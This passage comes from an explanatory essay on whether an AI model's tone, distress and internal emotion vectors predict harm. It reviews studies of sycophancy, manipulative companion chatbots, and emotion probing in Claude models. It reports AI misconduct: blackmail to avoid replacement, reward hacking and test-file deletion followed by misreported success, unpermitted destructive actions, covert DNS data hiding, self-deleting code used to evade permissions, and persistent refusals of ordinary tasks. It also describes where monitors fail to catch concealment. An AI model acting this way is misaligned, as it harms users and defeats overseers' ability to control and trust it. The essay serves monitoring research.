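| Answers with a hedge, such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |

A simple classifier that used these differences, along with how often each chatbot used ellipses, identified the deceptive chatbot 75.6% of the time. Wording can therefore help identify deception, at least in this game. But the useful features were evasiveness and hedging, and a chatbot can dodge a question in a cheerful or an anxious tone. The researchers didn't measure sentiment or politeness.

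The classifier's task was also much easier than a developer's. It compared two chatbots answering questions about the same incident, and exactly one of them was deceptive. A developer usually has a single reply and no honest version to compare it with. There were only three scenarios, and the guilty chatbot had a different story in each, so some of the differences may come from the stories rather than from deception.

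Hedging may not be a reliable sign elsewhere either. In Hauch's analysis of human lies, people telling the truth used slightly more words expressing uncertainty than liars did.

Players who asked about factual details, such as access logs and timestamps, were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for those who didn't. This doesn't show that checking facts is useless, because the game gave players only the conversation and nothing to check the answers against. An engineer who doubted the agent's report about the customer records could count the records to check it.

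### Models trained to sound warm

The experiments on flattering advice found that a warm style did not by itself make people more convinced that they were right, but they left open whether training a model to sound warm also changes what it says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, April 2026). They used five models: two sizes of Llama, one model each from the Mistral and Qwen families, and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

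The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies to sound warmer, with more empathy and validation, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained each model further on the rewritten replies. People who compared the results rated the retrained models as warmer than the originals.

Next came questions with checkable answers on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points to the error rate on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge, and about 7.4 on average. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.)

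The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. The table shows how much more often the warm models were wrong than the originals.

| Question | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No additions | 7.4 |
| The user expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| The user expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| The user states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The user states a wrong belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

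In the researchers' illustration, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathises and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" A detector that rewarded empathy would probably rate this reply above a plain correction. The gap was largest for sad users, whom a developer might most want a model to treat warmly.

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These "cold" models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. They were consistently more accurate than the warm models, so the warm style, or something that came with it, probably caused the errors. The two sets of replies may have differed in more than warmth. The warm models' answers were shorter, for example, but adjusting for length reduced the average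 effect only to 7.0 points.

Simply instructing three of the models to be warm had a similar effect, but a smaller and less consistent one.

Standard tests would have missed the problem. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They also scored about as well on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

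This doesn't make warmth a good warning sign of errors. The study compared models, not individual replies, so it doesn't show that a given model's warmest replies are its least accurate. Even for comparing models, warmth is a weak signal. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and its warm version gets 27 wrong. A reviewer who read only the warm version's replies would find errors in 27% of them, compared with 23.5% in an even mix of the two. But a developer who took warmth as a reason to read fewer replies would be skipping replies from the less accurate model.

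The models are also old by late 2026, and companies may use more careful training that rewards warmth and accuracy together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this drawback.

### When affection is the method

Some companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, do harm through their affectionate wording, whereas a warm model that gives a wrong answer does harm through the answer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what companion chatbots say when a user tries to leave.

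Researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular companion apps, saying goodbye after four exchanges. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The chatbots tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or carried on as if nobody had said goodbye. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, did none of this, so a companion chatbot doesn't have to behave this way.

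To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
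|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(The chatbot's replies in the table are shortened, and the neutral goodbye had different wording in the two experiments.)

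All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer, but enjoyment did not explain the effect. Questionnaire answers suggested that people stayed out of curiosity after the promise of "one more thing" and out of anger after several of the other replies. In a sample of participants who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who offered to talk again after eight that evening.

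The most effective reply, the "one more thing" message, was also among the least objectionable. People who read it were no more inclined to quit or complain about the app than those who read the neutral goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues think its politeness and pleasant tone may have helped to hide the manipulation, though people still rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. The HBS AI Institute, in an announcement for a talk by De Freitas in August 2026, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation if they perceive an intention to manipulate them. A manipulative message may therefore work better if it sounds innocent.

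A hostility detector would probably flag a chatbot that describes grabbing the user's arm, but not one that says it has one more thing to tell them. It could also easily miss "I exist solely for you" because the line sounds affectionate. A neediness detector would be more likely to flag that line.

The harm in the experiment was small. The most effective reply kept people chatting for only about a minute and a half, and the researchers paid them for their time. The harm could be greater for a lonely person who gets these replies every night, but the study didn't follow anyone long enough to tell. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some users may want a character who behaves dramatically. The study also doesn't show that the companies planned these replies, since a model could have learned them from fiction.

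A chatbot might say "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" because it forgot to mention that two medicines are dangerous together, or because it is trying to manipulate someone into talking longer. A reviewer would have to read what the chatbot says next to tell which.

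## What does it mean when a model sounds distressed?

A distressed tone could be good evidence that a model is behaving badly, even though a pleasant tone is weak evidence that it is behaving well. People often sound upset when something has gone wrong, and models learn to write from people. But what went wrong may not be the model's behavior. A model may sound distressed after deleting someone's files, but also after hundreds of attempts to use a broken tool, or while refusing to help with a crime.

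### What Anthropic's monitors found

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, LLM judges graded the model's apparent affect from strongly negative to strongly positive. Anthropic did this to study the model's welfare, not to look for misconduct.

The judges found negative affect in 3.6% of training environments (the practice tasks a model learns from) and in 1–2% of cases in real use. Strongly negative affect appeared in at most 0.01% of cases. Anthropic also found that its existing models showed negative affect in 1.7% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat website. In 97% of those, Claude had failed at a task and the user had criticised it.

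The pattern mostly held for later models. The table gives figures from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), Claude Mythos 5 (whose public version, with extra safeguards, is Fable 5) and Claude Opus 5 (2026).

| Model and month | Negative affect on Claude.ai | Share of it due to task failure | Negative affect in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 2.6% | 92.3% | 2.3% |
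| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | 2.1% | about 98% | 1.4% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 3.8% | 94.1% | 2.4% |

Small differences between these figures may mean little, since Opus 4.8 scored 2.6% on Claude.ai in May but 3.1% in the comparison Anthropic published in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives no causes for the differences, but it reports that Sonnet 5's affect was neutral more often than that of other recent models.

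"Task failure" includes some conduct that a developer would want to know about. In the Claude Code sessions where Mythos 5's affect was negative, the most common cause was acting without the user's permission (34.7%). Another 11.6% involved confident errors and false claims. Someone who read only these sessions might therefore find something harmful in nearly half of them. Anthropic doesn't report how common such conduct was in the other sessions, but it was probably much rarer, so this is the strongest evidence for a distress alarm in any of these figures.

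The model's distress seems to come mostly after the user has complained. Anthropic describes Claude expressing frustration and criticising itself when a user criticises its failures. If an agent deletes a file without permission and the user doesn't notice, the agent has no criticism to respond to. A detector for the model's distress may therefore find and miss many of the same cases as a detector for the user's frustration. The judges may also have sometimes confused the model's distress with the user's frustration, since some of the causes they listed, such as criticism of overlong explanations, describe what the user felt.

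Anthropic's affect monitoring also missed every case of a problem that users reported. Several users inside Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had given up on a task, claiming that it was too difficult and that it did not wish to continue. It kept refusing even after several more messages. Anthropic received enough of these reports to suspect that they were more than isolated incidents, but it doesn't explain why its monitoring missed them. The model may have declined in an even tone, which would leave an affect monitor with little to detect.

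### How rejection drove Gemma to despair

These figures come from ordinary use, where failure and criticism usually occur together. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) instead controlled the conditions. They gave nine models from seven families a task, then repeatedly told each model that its answer was wrong.

Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Others were real users' requests or simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, where the model's first answer was probably right. The rejections were mostly neutral ("No, that's not right. Try again."), though some were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. Conversations lasted three to eight turns.

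Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4,000 responses from each model for frustration, from 0 to 10. When GPT-5-mini rescored 260 of them, 78% of its scores were within one point of Claude's. The table gives shortened examples of the levels.

| Score | Example |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | "I apologize for repeatedly failing to find the correct solution." |
| 3–4 | "I am deeply frustrated that I'm consistently failing" |
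| 5–6 | "Why is my brain struggling?" … "SOLUTION: NO SOLUTION." |
| 7–8 | "Im giving in!!! Im giving up:(" |
| 9–10 | "SOLUTION: IM BREAKING DOWN NOT== SOLVABLE!!!!" |

Only Google's models often reached the upper levels. More than 70% of the eight-turn runs with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model, scored 5 or higher. Its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Google's Gemini models also showed elevated distress, though without Gemma's incoherent breakdowns. For Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo, fewer than 1% of responses scored 5 or higher. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

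The researchers traced much of the difference to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They gave three finished models and their raw versions the beginning of a reply and let each continue it. When the beginning was a calm start to a puzzle answer, 6% of the finished Gemma's continuations sounded highly frustrated, compared with 2% for raw Gemma and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo. The three raw models gave fairly similar results.

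This makes distress a poor basis for comparing models from different companies. An alarm set at 5 would go off constantly for Gemma and almost never for GPT-5.2 on the same puzzles, whatever else they did. Comparing models from the same company has the same problem. Anthropic simulated users who upset its models and found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 became more distressed each time a user repeated a criticism, while later models stayed fairly steady. A developer who relied on distress would have recorded an improvement in safety even if the newer models made just as many mistakes.

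Soligo and colleagues also found a way to make Gemma's responses calmer. They paired 280 of its frustrated responses with calm responses to the same puzzles, then trained it to prefer the calm ones, a method called direct preference optimisation. The share of responses scoring 5 or higher fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to types of question not used in the training, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. Training Gemma only to imitate calm responses failed. Adding reassurance to the prompt helped, but 10.5% still scored 5 or higher.

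The fix prevented breakdowns but didn't reliably stop those already under way. When the researchers gave the retrained model most of a severely distressed response and let it continue, 38% of the continuations still scored 5 or higher. They tested the fix on only one model. Whether such training removes whatever drives the distress or only the distressed language is a separate question.

### Did the distressed models behave worse?

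The Gemma study contains little evidence that models that sounded distressed also did harm. Soligo and colleagues scored the models' wording, and most of what they elicited was self-criticism. As examples of worse conduct, they cite a news report that Gemini deleted an entire project after an apparent crisis of self-worth, and they quote Gemini Flash saying it would not respond to any more messages containing "Wrong" or "Incorrect". The deletion was plainly harmful, but the refusal to respond is harder to judge because the user in these tests rejected every answer regardless of its quality.

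Some of the distressed answers seem correct. The examples at 5–6 and 9–10 both conclude that the puzzle can't be solved, and the number puzzles in the test were unsolvable. A model that calmly offered another false solution would have scored better on frustration but worse on accuracy. The study doesn't report how often either kind of answer occurred, so it can't show whether distress and accuracy were correlated overall.

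In an example from Anthropic, the misleading part came after the distress. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to prove an inequality that could not be proved. The model quickly noticed that the problem was underspecified but tried anyway, writing "ugh" and "I'm stuck" as its attempts failed. It then switched to a trivial special case, which it reworked 56 times, and finally presented an incorrect proof with confidence. A reviewer who read only the unhappy passages would have seen an honest struggle and missed the false claim.

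Distress may still precede misconduct in some cases. Anthropic sometimes saw internal activity associated with desperation rise before reward hacking, but it measured the model's activations rather than its words.

### Distress as a sign of a broken task

In another of Anthropic's examples, Mythos Preview needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output. The model tried 847 times. It left comments such as "This is getting desperate" in its code and repeatedly redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

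A distress alarm would have correctly signaled a problem, but the original fault was in the tool. In trying to get a result, the model opened network ports and hid information in DNS queries, the requests computers make to look up website addresses. On a company's network, such workarounds could break security rules. An engineer who received the alarm should repair the tool and check what the model did while the tool was failing.

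Training produces many cases in which a model sounds distressed. Opus 5 was given an ambiguous probability problem, for which 1/3 and 2/5 were both defensible answers, and changed its mind 30 times before choosing one. Its reasoning included "ARGH ARGH ARGH" and "WHY IS THIS SO HARD", and the judge gave it the highest possible score for distress. If many attempts at one problem sound like this, the developer has good reason to check whether the problem has a single right answer. Anthropic reports that it sometimes used indicators of negative affect to find and fix poorly framed tasks.

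The signal is probably better used to find faulty tasks than to look for misconduct. A developer can check a flagged task by rereading it, so a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. It also doesn't matter much if the signal misses most of the faulty tasks, because each one it finds is an improvement.

A model can also sound distressed for reasons unrelated to the task's quality. In a failure called answer thrashing, the model tries to write one word but keeps producing another, and expresses anger or distress when it notices. Anthropic estimates that this affected about 0.01% of training transcripts. The model usually recovered, though it sometimes gave up and returned an empty answer. Judges also recorded negative affect when Claude was practising conversations about self-harm and wrote things like "I feel sad about your situation". That may be an appropriate response to someone in trouble,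 and a monitor that counted it as a fault would penalise sympathy.

### The distressed but correct refusal

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025, it reported a pattern of apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, mainly when they persisted after the model had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them. The invented chatbot that told a stalker "I'm upset by this request and I refuse" resembles this reported behavior.

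Such refusals are a small part of all negative affect. In Opus 5's conversations on Claude.ai, refused requests for illegal content, often followed by persistent pressure, made up 1.5% of the negative cases. That is roughly 23 of about 1,520 negative cases in Anthropic's sample of about 40,000 conversations. For Opus 4.8, the closest category made up 3.6% of the negative cases, but it also included people who disclosed a serious crisis.

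In ordinary use, distressed refusals would add only a few false alarms. They matter much more when a developer is checking how a model handles harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 illegal requests and helps with the other 50. It sounds distressed in 10% of its refusals but only 2% of the cases where it helps, since people who get what they want have less reason to argue. A distress alarm then flags 95 correct refusals and one harmful reply. Only about 1% of the flagged conversations are harmful, compared with 5% of all conversations, so a reviewer would do better to pick conversations at random.

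The alarm would also rank models in the wrong order. A second model that helped with all 1,000 requests would set it off only 20 times, compared with 96 for the first, so a developer who wanted fewer alarms would choose the second model.

These rates are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish the share of refusals that sound distressed. But the alarm fails this way whenever a model is more likely to sound distressed when it refuses than when it helps. That seems likely when users respond to refusals with pressure or abuse.

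The distress can still help developers find misuse by users, such as when Claude sounds increasingly upset while someone repeats an illegal request. For this purpose, the monitor has to record the refusal separately, so that the reviewer knows from the start that the model did the right thing.

### Letting the model leave

Anthropic treated the distress in Opus 4 as a possible problem for the model rather than as misconduct. In August 2025 it let Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its chat apps, as a last resort against persistently harmful or abusive users. Users can't add messages to an ended conversation, but they can start a new one immediately.

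Ending a conversation, like refusing a request, can harm someone who needs help. Someone who is suicidal may be abusive to a chatbot and still need its help. Anthropic therefore told Claude not to end a conversation when a person might be about to hurt themselves or someone else. A developer who monitors this feature should check whose conversations were ended and why, because the model's tone when it left doesn't show this.

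A model can also want to leave a conversation without being distressed. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 said in interviews that it preferred to have the option to leave with abusive users whether or not it was feeling distress, because the option gave it a minimal level of control. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, notes that Mythos 5 expressed a similar wish and does have the ability to leave. The option has not been available everywhere, and Mythos Preview objected in interviews that Claude Code lacked it.

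Models' preference for being able to end interactions seems weaker when it means giving up some helpfulness. Anthropic had five models choose between changes that might benefit the model and small improvements in helpfulness. On average, they chose the ability to end interactions 23% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the changes. Interviews and choices can therefore give different impressions of what a model prefers, and neither shows whether the model would benefit from the change.

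### When the outburst is the harm

Some emotional outbursts are harmful in themselves. In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Gemini for help with questions about ageing when it told him he was a burden on society and should die. He had done nothing to provoke it, and Google acknowledged the reply broke its policies. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and berated several early users. A hostility detector would probably have caught these messages.

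These cases became public because recipients shared the messages, so they don't show how common such outbursts are. They do show that emotional replies aren't always harmless. A message like the one from Gemini could be dangerous to someone already thinking about suicide.

Hostility and distress need separate scores. In an open-ended test by Soligo and colleagues, Gemma expressed the most fear, depression and frustration of the open models, but not the most anger. Most of its outbursts were about its own failures. Such an outburst might be unpleasant to read, but it isn't an attack on the reader.

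Swearing is a similar case. During training, Opus 4.8 couldn't decide which local web addresses a piece of code should accept. After repeatedly declaring its choice final, it wrote "Moving the fuck on" in its reasoning and then changed its mind again. A profanity filter would treat this the same as an insult to a user, but the model was swearing at its own indecision. The sensible response is to ask why it couldn't settle on an answer.

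A model can also do harm by mirroring a user's distress. Anthropic found that Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes responded very emotionally to distressed users, while later models generally stayed calm and supportive. Someone having a panic attack could be worse off with a chatbot that also seems to be panicking. Here the apparent affect may itself be the problem, so a lower affect score in a newer model is a real improvement.

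### Harm by the model and harm to it

Anthropic monitors Claude's apparent emotions mainly because it thinks Claude might have experiences that matter morally, though it says it is deeply uncertain about this. If Claude does have such experiences, it could be suffering when it sounds miserable, and its developer would have a reason to fix the cause even if no user was affected.

A model's distressed words are weak evidence about its welfare, as Anthropic acknowledges. Inferring welfare from them assumes that the emotion in the text accurately reflects the states of whatever might be having the experience, and that those states matter in roughly the way human ones do. Neither assumption has been established. The model might instead be playing a role, or reproducing a pattern it learned from how frustrated people write.

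Calm wording is no more reliable than distressed wording. An outside critic argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* that Claude Opus 4.7 appears to have "learned to give approved answers" when asked about its own condition. Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, found that Mythos Preview would write cheerful corporate prose without protest when instructed to, but often declined if told that the user didn't care whether the task got done. If that reflects a real preference, the model's tone while it worked didn't show it.

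Even if distress were a perfect measure of suffering, it would not show that the model had done anything wrong. Opus 5 may have been worse off in the roughly 67 sampled conversations where users became abusive, but the users were responsible for the abuse. The coding assistant that lied about the software tests did harm and gave no sign of being harmed. A company that combined harm to the model and harm by the model in one "negative affect" score might see the score rise because of abusive users and restrict the model instead of stopping the abuse.

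## Do emotion signals inside a model predict harm better than its words?

A model can write calmly while it cheats, and distress in its text doesn't always mean it is doing something wrong. Some researchers look for signs of emotion in the numbers a model computes before it writes, which might reveal misconduct that the text doesn't show. In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers described patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and affect how often it cheats. Results from other models and other kinds of misconduct have since made those patterns harder to use as a warning.

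### How to build an emotion vector

For every token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model processes, each layer of its network passes a long list of numbers to the next. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in these lists that go with particular emotions. They did this in five steps:

1. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
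2. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in total.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. This removes what all the stories have in common and leaves what is distinctive about, say, the desperate ones.
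5. They ran emotionally neutral text through the model, found the main directions in which its activations varied (enough to account for half the variance), and removed those directions from every vector.

If *v* is the vector after step 4 and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the neutral directions, each of length 1, then step 5 is:

*v*′ = *v* − (*u*₁ · *v*) *u*₁ − (*u*₂ · *v*) *u*₂ − …

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. To use the finished vector as a probe, one projects the model's current activations *h* onto it:

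*reading* = (*h* · *v*′) / |*v*′|

Here |*v*′| is the vector's length. Suppose a network has only two numbers per token, and step 4 gives a "desperate" vector of (0.6, 0.8). If neutral texts differ only in the second number, step 5 removes that part and leaves (0.6, 0). Activations of (3, 1) then give a reading of 3, and activations of (−1, 2) give −1. Without step 5, the readings would be 2.6 and 1, and some of the apparent desperation in the second case would have nothing to do with emotion.

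To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the same vector to its activations while it is working, then see whether its behaviour changes.

### The Tylenol test

A vector built from emotional stories might respond only to emotional words. To check, Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the number in messages such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and took readings just before Claude's reply. The doses ranged from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. As the dose rose, the "afraid" reading went up and the "calm" one went down.

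In another version, the user feels "really great", has no more pain and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The researchers compared a dose of 1,000 milligrams with a life-threatening dose of 8,000. The "terrified" reading showed no clear difference in the early layers, but in later layers it was higher for the larger dose. A sentiment word list would score the two messages the same, so the internal signal here contains information that the tone of the words doesn't.

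That information is about danger to the user, though, not anything the model did wrong. Anthropic's summary of its research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives a similar example. When a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, low-income users with "high-spending behavior", the "angry" vector was active while Claude recognised in its reasoning that the request was harmful. An alarm for anger would have gone off because the model noticed the problem.

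The readings also reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words, no matter whose it is, so the "desperate" vector responds to a desperate character in a story as well as to Claude's own difficulties. The position of the reading helps to separate the user's emotion from the reply's. In eight conversations where the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, readings at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with readings just before Claude's reply. The readings just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with those during it. A monitor could therefore get an early indication of the reply's emotional content, but it would still have to distinguish Claude's situation from that of a character Claude is writing about.

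### Steering towards blackmail and cheating

To test whether the vectors affect misconduct, Anthropic put an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, it used blackmail 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" raised this rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The released model rarely blackmails anyone in these tests.

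Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but adding a large amount made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, so "nervous" and "desperate" had opposite effects even though both are unpleasant emotions.

The researchers then gave Claude programming tasks with requirements it could not legitimately meet. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could. The "desperate" reading rose after each failure and spiked when Claude considered cheating. Claude found a shortcut that worked only because of a pattern in the test data, and the reading fell once the tests passed. Steering toward "desperate" increased reward hacking and steering toward "calm" reduced it, which again supported a causal link.

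The tone of the text depended on which vector the researchers changed. When they reduced the "calm" vector, Claude cheated more and wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Increasing the "desperate" vector raised cheating just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes methodical, with no visible emotion. A detector that scored the text for emotion could have caught the first kind of cheating and missed the second.

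The strongest argument for looking inside the model is that it can cheat while its text stays composed. Anthropic suggests monitoring for spikes in desperation or panic as an early warning, partly because the same emotion can arise in many situations that a list of specific misbehaviours would leave out. But the model cheated this way after the researchers had added the desperation themselves. The result shows that the cause of cheating can be invisible in the text, but it doesn't show that models often cheat this way on their own or that a probe would catch them when they do.

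### Peaceful, relaxed and deleting files

Later that month, results from another model suggested the opposite. Engineers at Anthropic had seen early versions of Claude Mythos Preview take destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked, overwriting a colleague's work, or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. Anthropic took real transcripts of such sessions, cut them off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue each one many times with different vectors added.

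| Added vector | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

The personality traits in the last row had the same effect as the negative emotions, apparently because both made the model reason before acting, which usually led it to consider the risks. Anthropic calls the emotions' effect "somewhat unexpected" and compares it to how people in a bad mood ruminate and feel less able to act.

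The same pattern appeared without steering. On average, positive emotion readings were higher and negative ones lower just before a destructive action than just before a harmless choice in a similar transcript. However, every harmless choice was a pause to think. A model that confidently carries out a correct instruction may also have high positive readings, so the comparison doesn't show how many ordinary actions an alarm triggered by "relaxed" readings would flag.

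Even so, a developer who had learned from Sonnet 4.5 to watch for desperation and a lack of calm would have looked for the wrong signals in Mythos Preview. Steering it towards peacefulness to make it safer could have led it to delete more files.

Amplifying an internal signal about wrongdoing can also either increase or reduce misconduct. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate "features", to find one that responds to unsafe and risky code. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Strongly amplifying the feature made the model stop and refuse because the task was unsafe. Suppressing the feature also stopped the search, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate increase raised the rate of misconduct before a larger one reduced it. Anthropic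 thinks such a feature represents both the forbidden action and the disapproval attached to it. A high reading could therefore precede either the action or a refusal.

### When desperation falls too early

As in Sonnet 4.5, the "desperate" and "frustrated" readings in Mythos Preview rose when the model repeatedly failed at tasks, sometimes before reward hacking. Anthropic's examples show that this timing would be hard to use.

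When the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality, its "desperate" reading rose as honest attempts failed. The reading dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case, then spiked briefly when the model doubted that this would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as the model confidently presented its incorrect proof. An alarm for desperation would therefore have gone off during the honest work but not during the false claim. It could still have given the developer a reason to check the final answer, but only if they had kept a record of the earlier reading.

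When the model tried a broken tool 847 times, the "frustrated" signal peaked early and the "desperate" signal built up slowly. The "sorry" signal rose towards the end as the model redrafted its apology. These readings fit what the model wrote, so in this case the probe gave little information beyond the text.

### How well do probes and words agree?

Anthropic compared the two by asking Mythos Preview 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending. Probes measured emotion in the model's activations, and LLM judges scored the emotion it expressed. The correlations between the two measures ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence. Squaring these shows that each measure accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other for calm and 21% for valence. The model's words were therefore a very poor predictor of the probe's reading for calm, one of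 the two emotions that mattered most in the blackmail and cheating experiments.

Weak agreement between the probe and the model's words doesn't mean that the probe is right and the words are misleading. In one answer, the model described "something that functions like resistance" but not exactly distress. The judge scored the answer 1.2 out of 10 for expressed emotion, while the probe's reading for depression was two standard deviations above its average. Anthropic found that such disagreements mostly occurred when the model described an emotion without expressing it. A probe built from stories about sad characters might respond to any description of sadness, no matter who is sad.

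The questions also had nothing to do with misconduct. A probe and a judge could disagree about emotion in these answers and still predict equally well whether the model is about to delete someone's files.

### Emotions or situations?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests a reason why negative emotion goes with cheating in one set of cases and with caution in another. The vectors may represent the kind of situation the model is in, rather than emotions. This includes how tight the constraints are, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. The vectors would then be proxies for the situation, much as tone is a proxy for harm. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters will also respond to an agent running out of options.

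Peiris applies this to three kinds of episode:

- **Failed tasks.** A model with no way forward is in a situation that people associate with desperation. When it finds a way forward, even a dishonest one, the situation changes and the reading falls.
- **Destructive actions.** A capable agent with a clear plan is in a situation that people write about in positive terms, whatever the plan is.
- **Concealment.** A model that has broken a rule and wants to avoid suspicion is in a situation that may have no clear emotional counterpart.

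The emotion account can also explain some of this. People, too, feel desperate when they run out of options and relieved when they find one, and they can be satisfied with a wrong proof. Different emotions could also plausibly lead to different kinds of misconduct. Peiris anticipates this last reply and objects that it makes the emotion account hard to falsify, since one could always name another emotion for another kind of misconduct.

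For someone building a monitor, the disagreement matters most in the third case. Emotion probes can't detect anything the model represents in a direction unrelated to all 171 emotion vectors. If the model represents concealment that way, the probes would miss some of the most worrying behaviour, however well they worked on failed programming tasks.

Anthropic has published two examples of concealment by early versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it got around this by injecting code into a configuration file. It designed the code to delete itself afterwards and claimed in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. In the other, the model accidentally saw the answer to a task in a database and submitted it without saying so, widening the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features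 for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in both cases, but Anthropic didn't report emotion readings for either.

Peiris therefore proposes running the emotion probes on these two episodes. If the emotion readings stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the important information lies outside the emotion vectors. If the readings change along with the features, the emotion account remains plausible. The permissions case is especially useful because a tool that translates activations into words produced "escalating excitement" while the model built the exploit, but purely strategic terms while it hid what it had done. Peiris also suggests the reverse check, testing whether features for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" reading rises on failed tasks.

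It is unclear whether anyone has directly compared how well a model's internal emotion signals and its words predict harm. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, notes that if the "desperate" vector merely tags contexts that people associate with desperation, the vectors are evidence about what models imitate. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews three studies of emotion-like states in models and concludes that they have found internal states that affect behaviour, but haven't established that those states play the role that pleasant and unpleasant feelings play in people. Preferences, value judgments or role-play could explain many of the results. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, asks what the vectors would have to do to serve the functions of human emotions.

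The concealment cases also suggest that a developer might do better to look for signs of misconduct than for emotion. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that they were transgressive. In an earlier example, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. It deleted a test file, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. A feature for self-aware rule breaking was active at the time. This resembles the coding assistant's cheerful lie, and the feature carried information that the model's final report left out.

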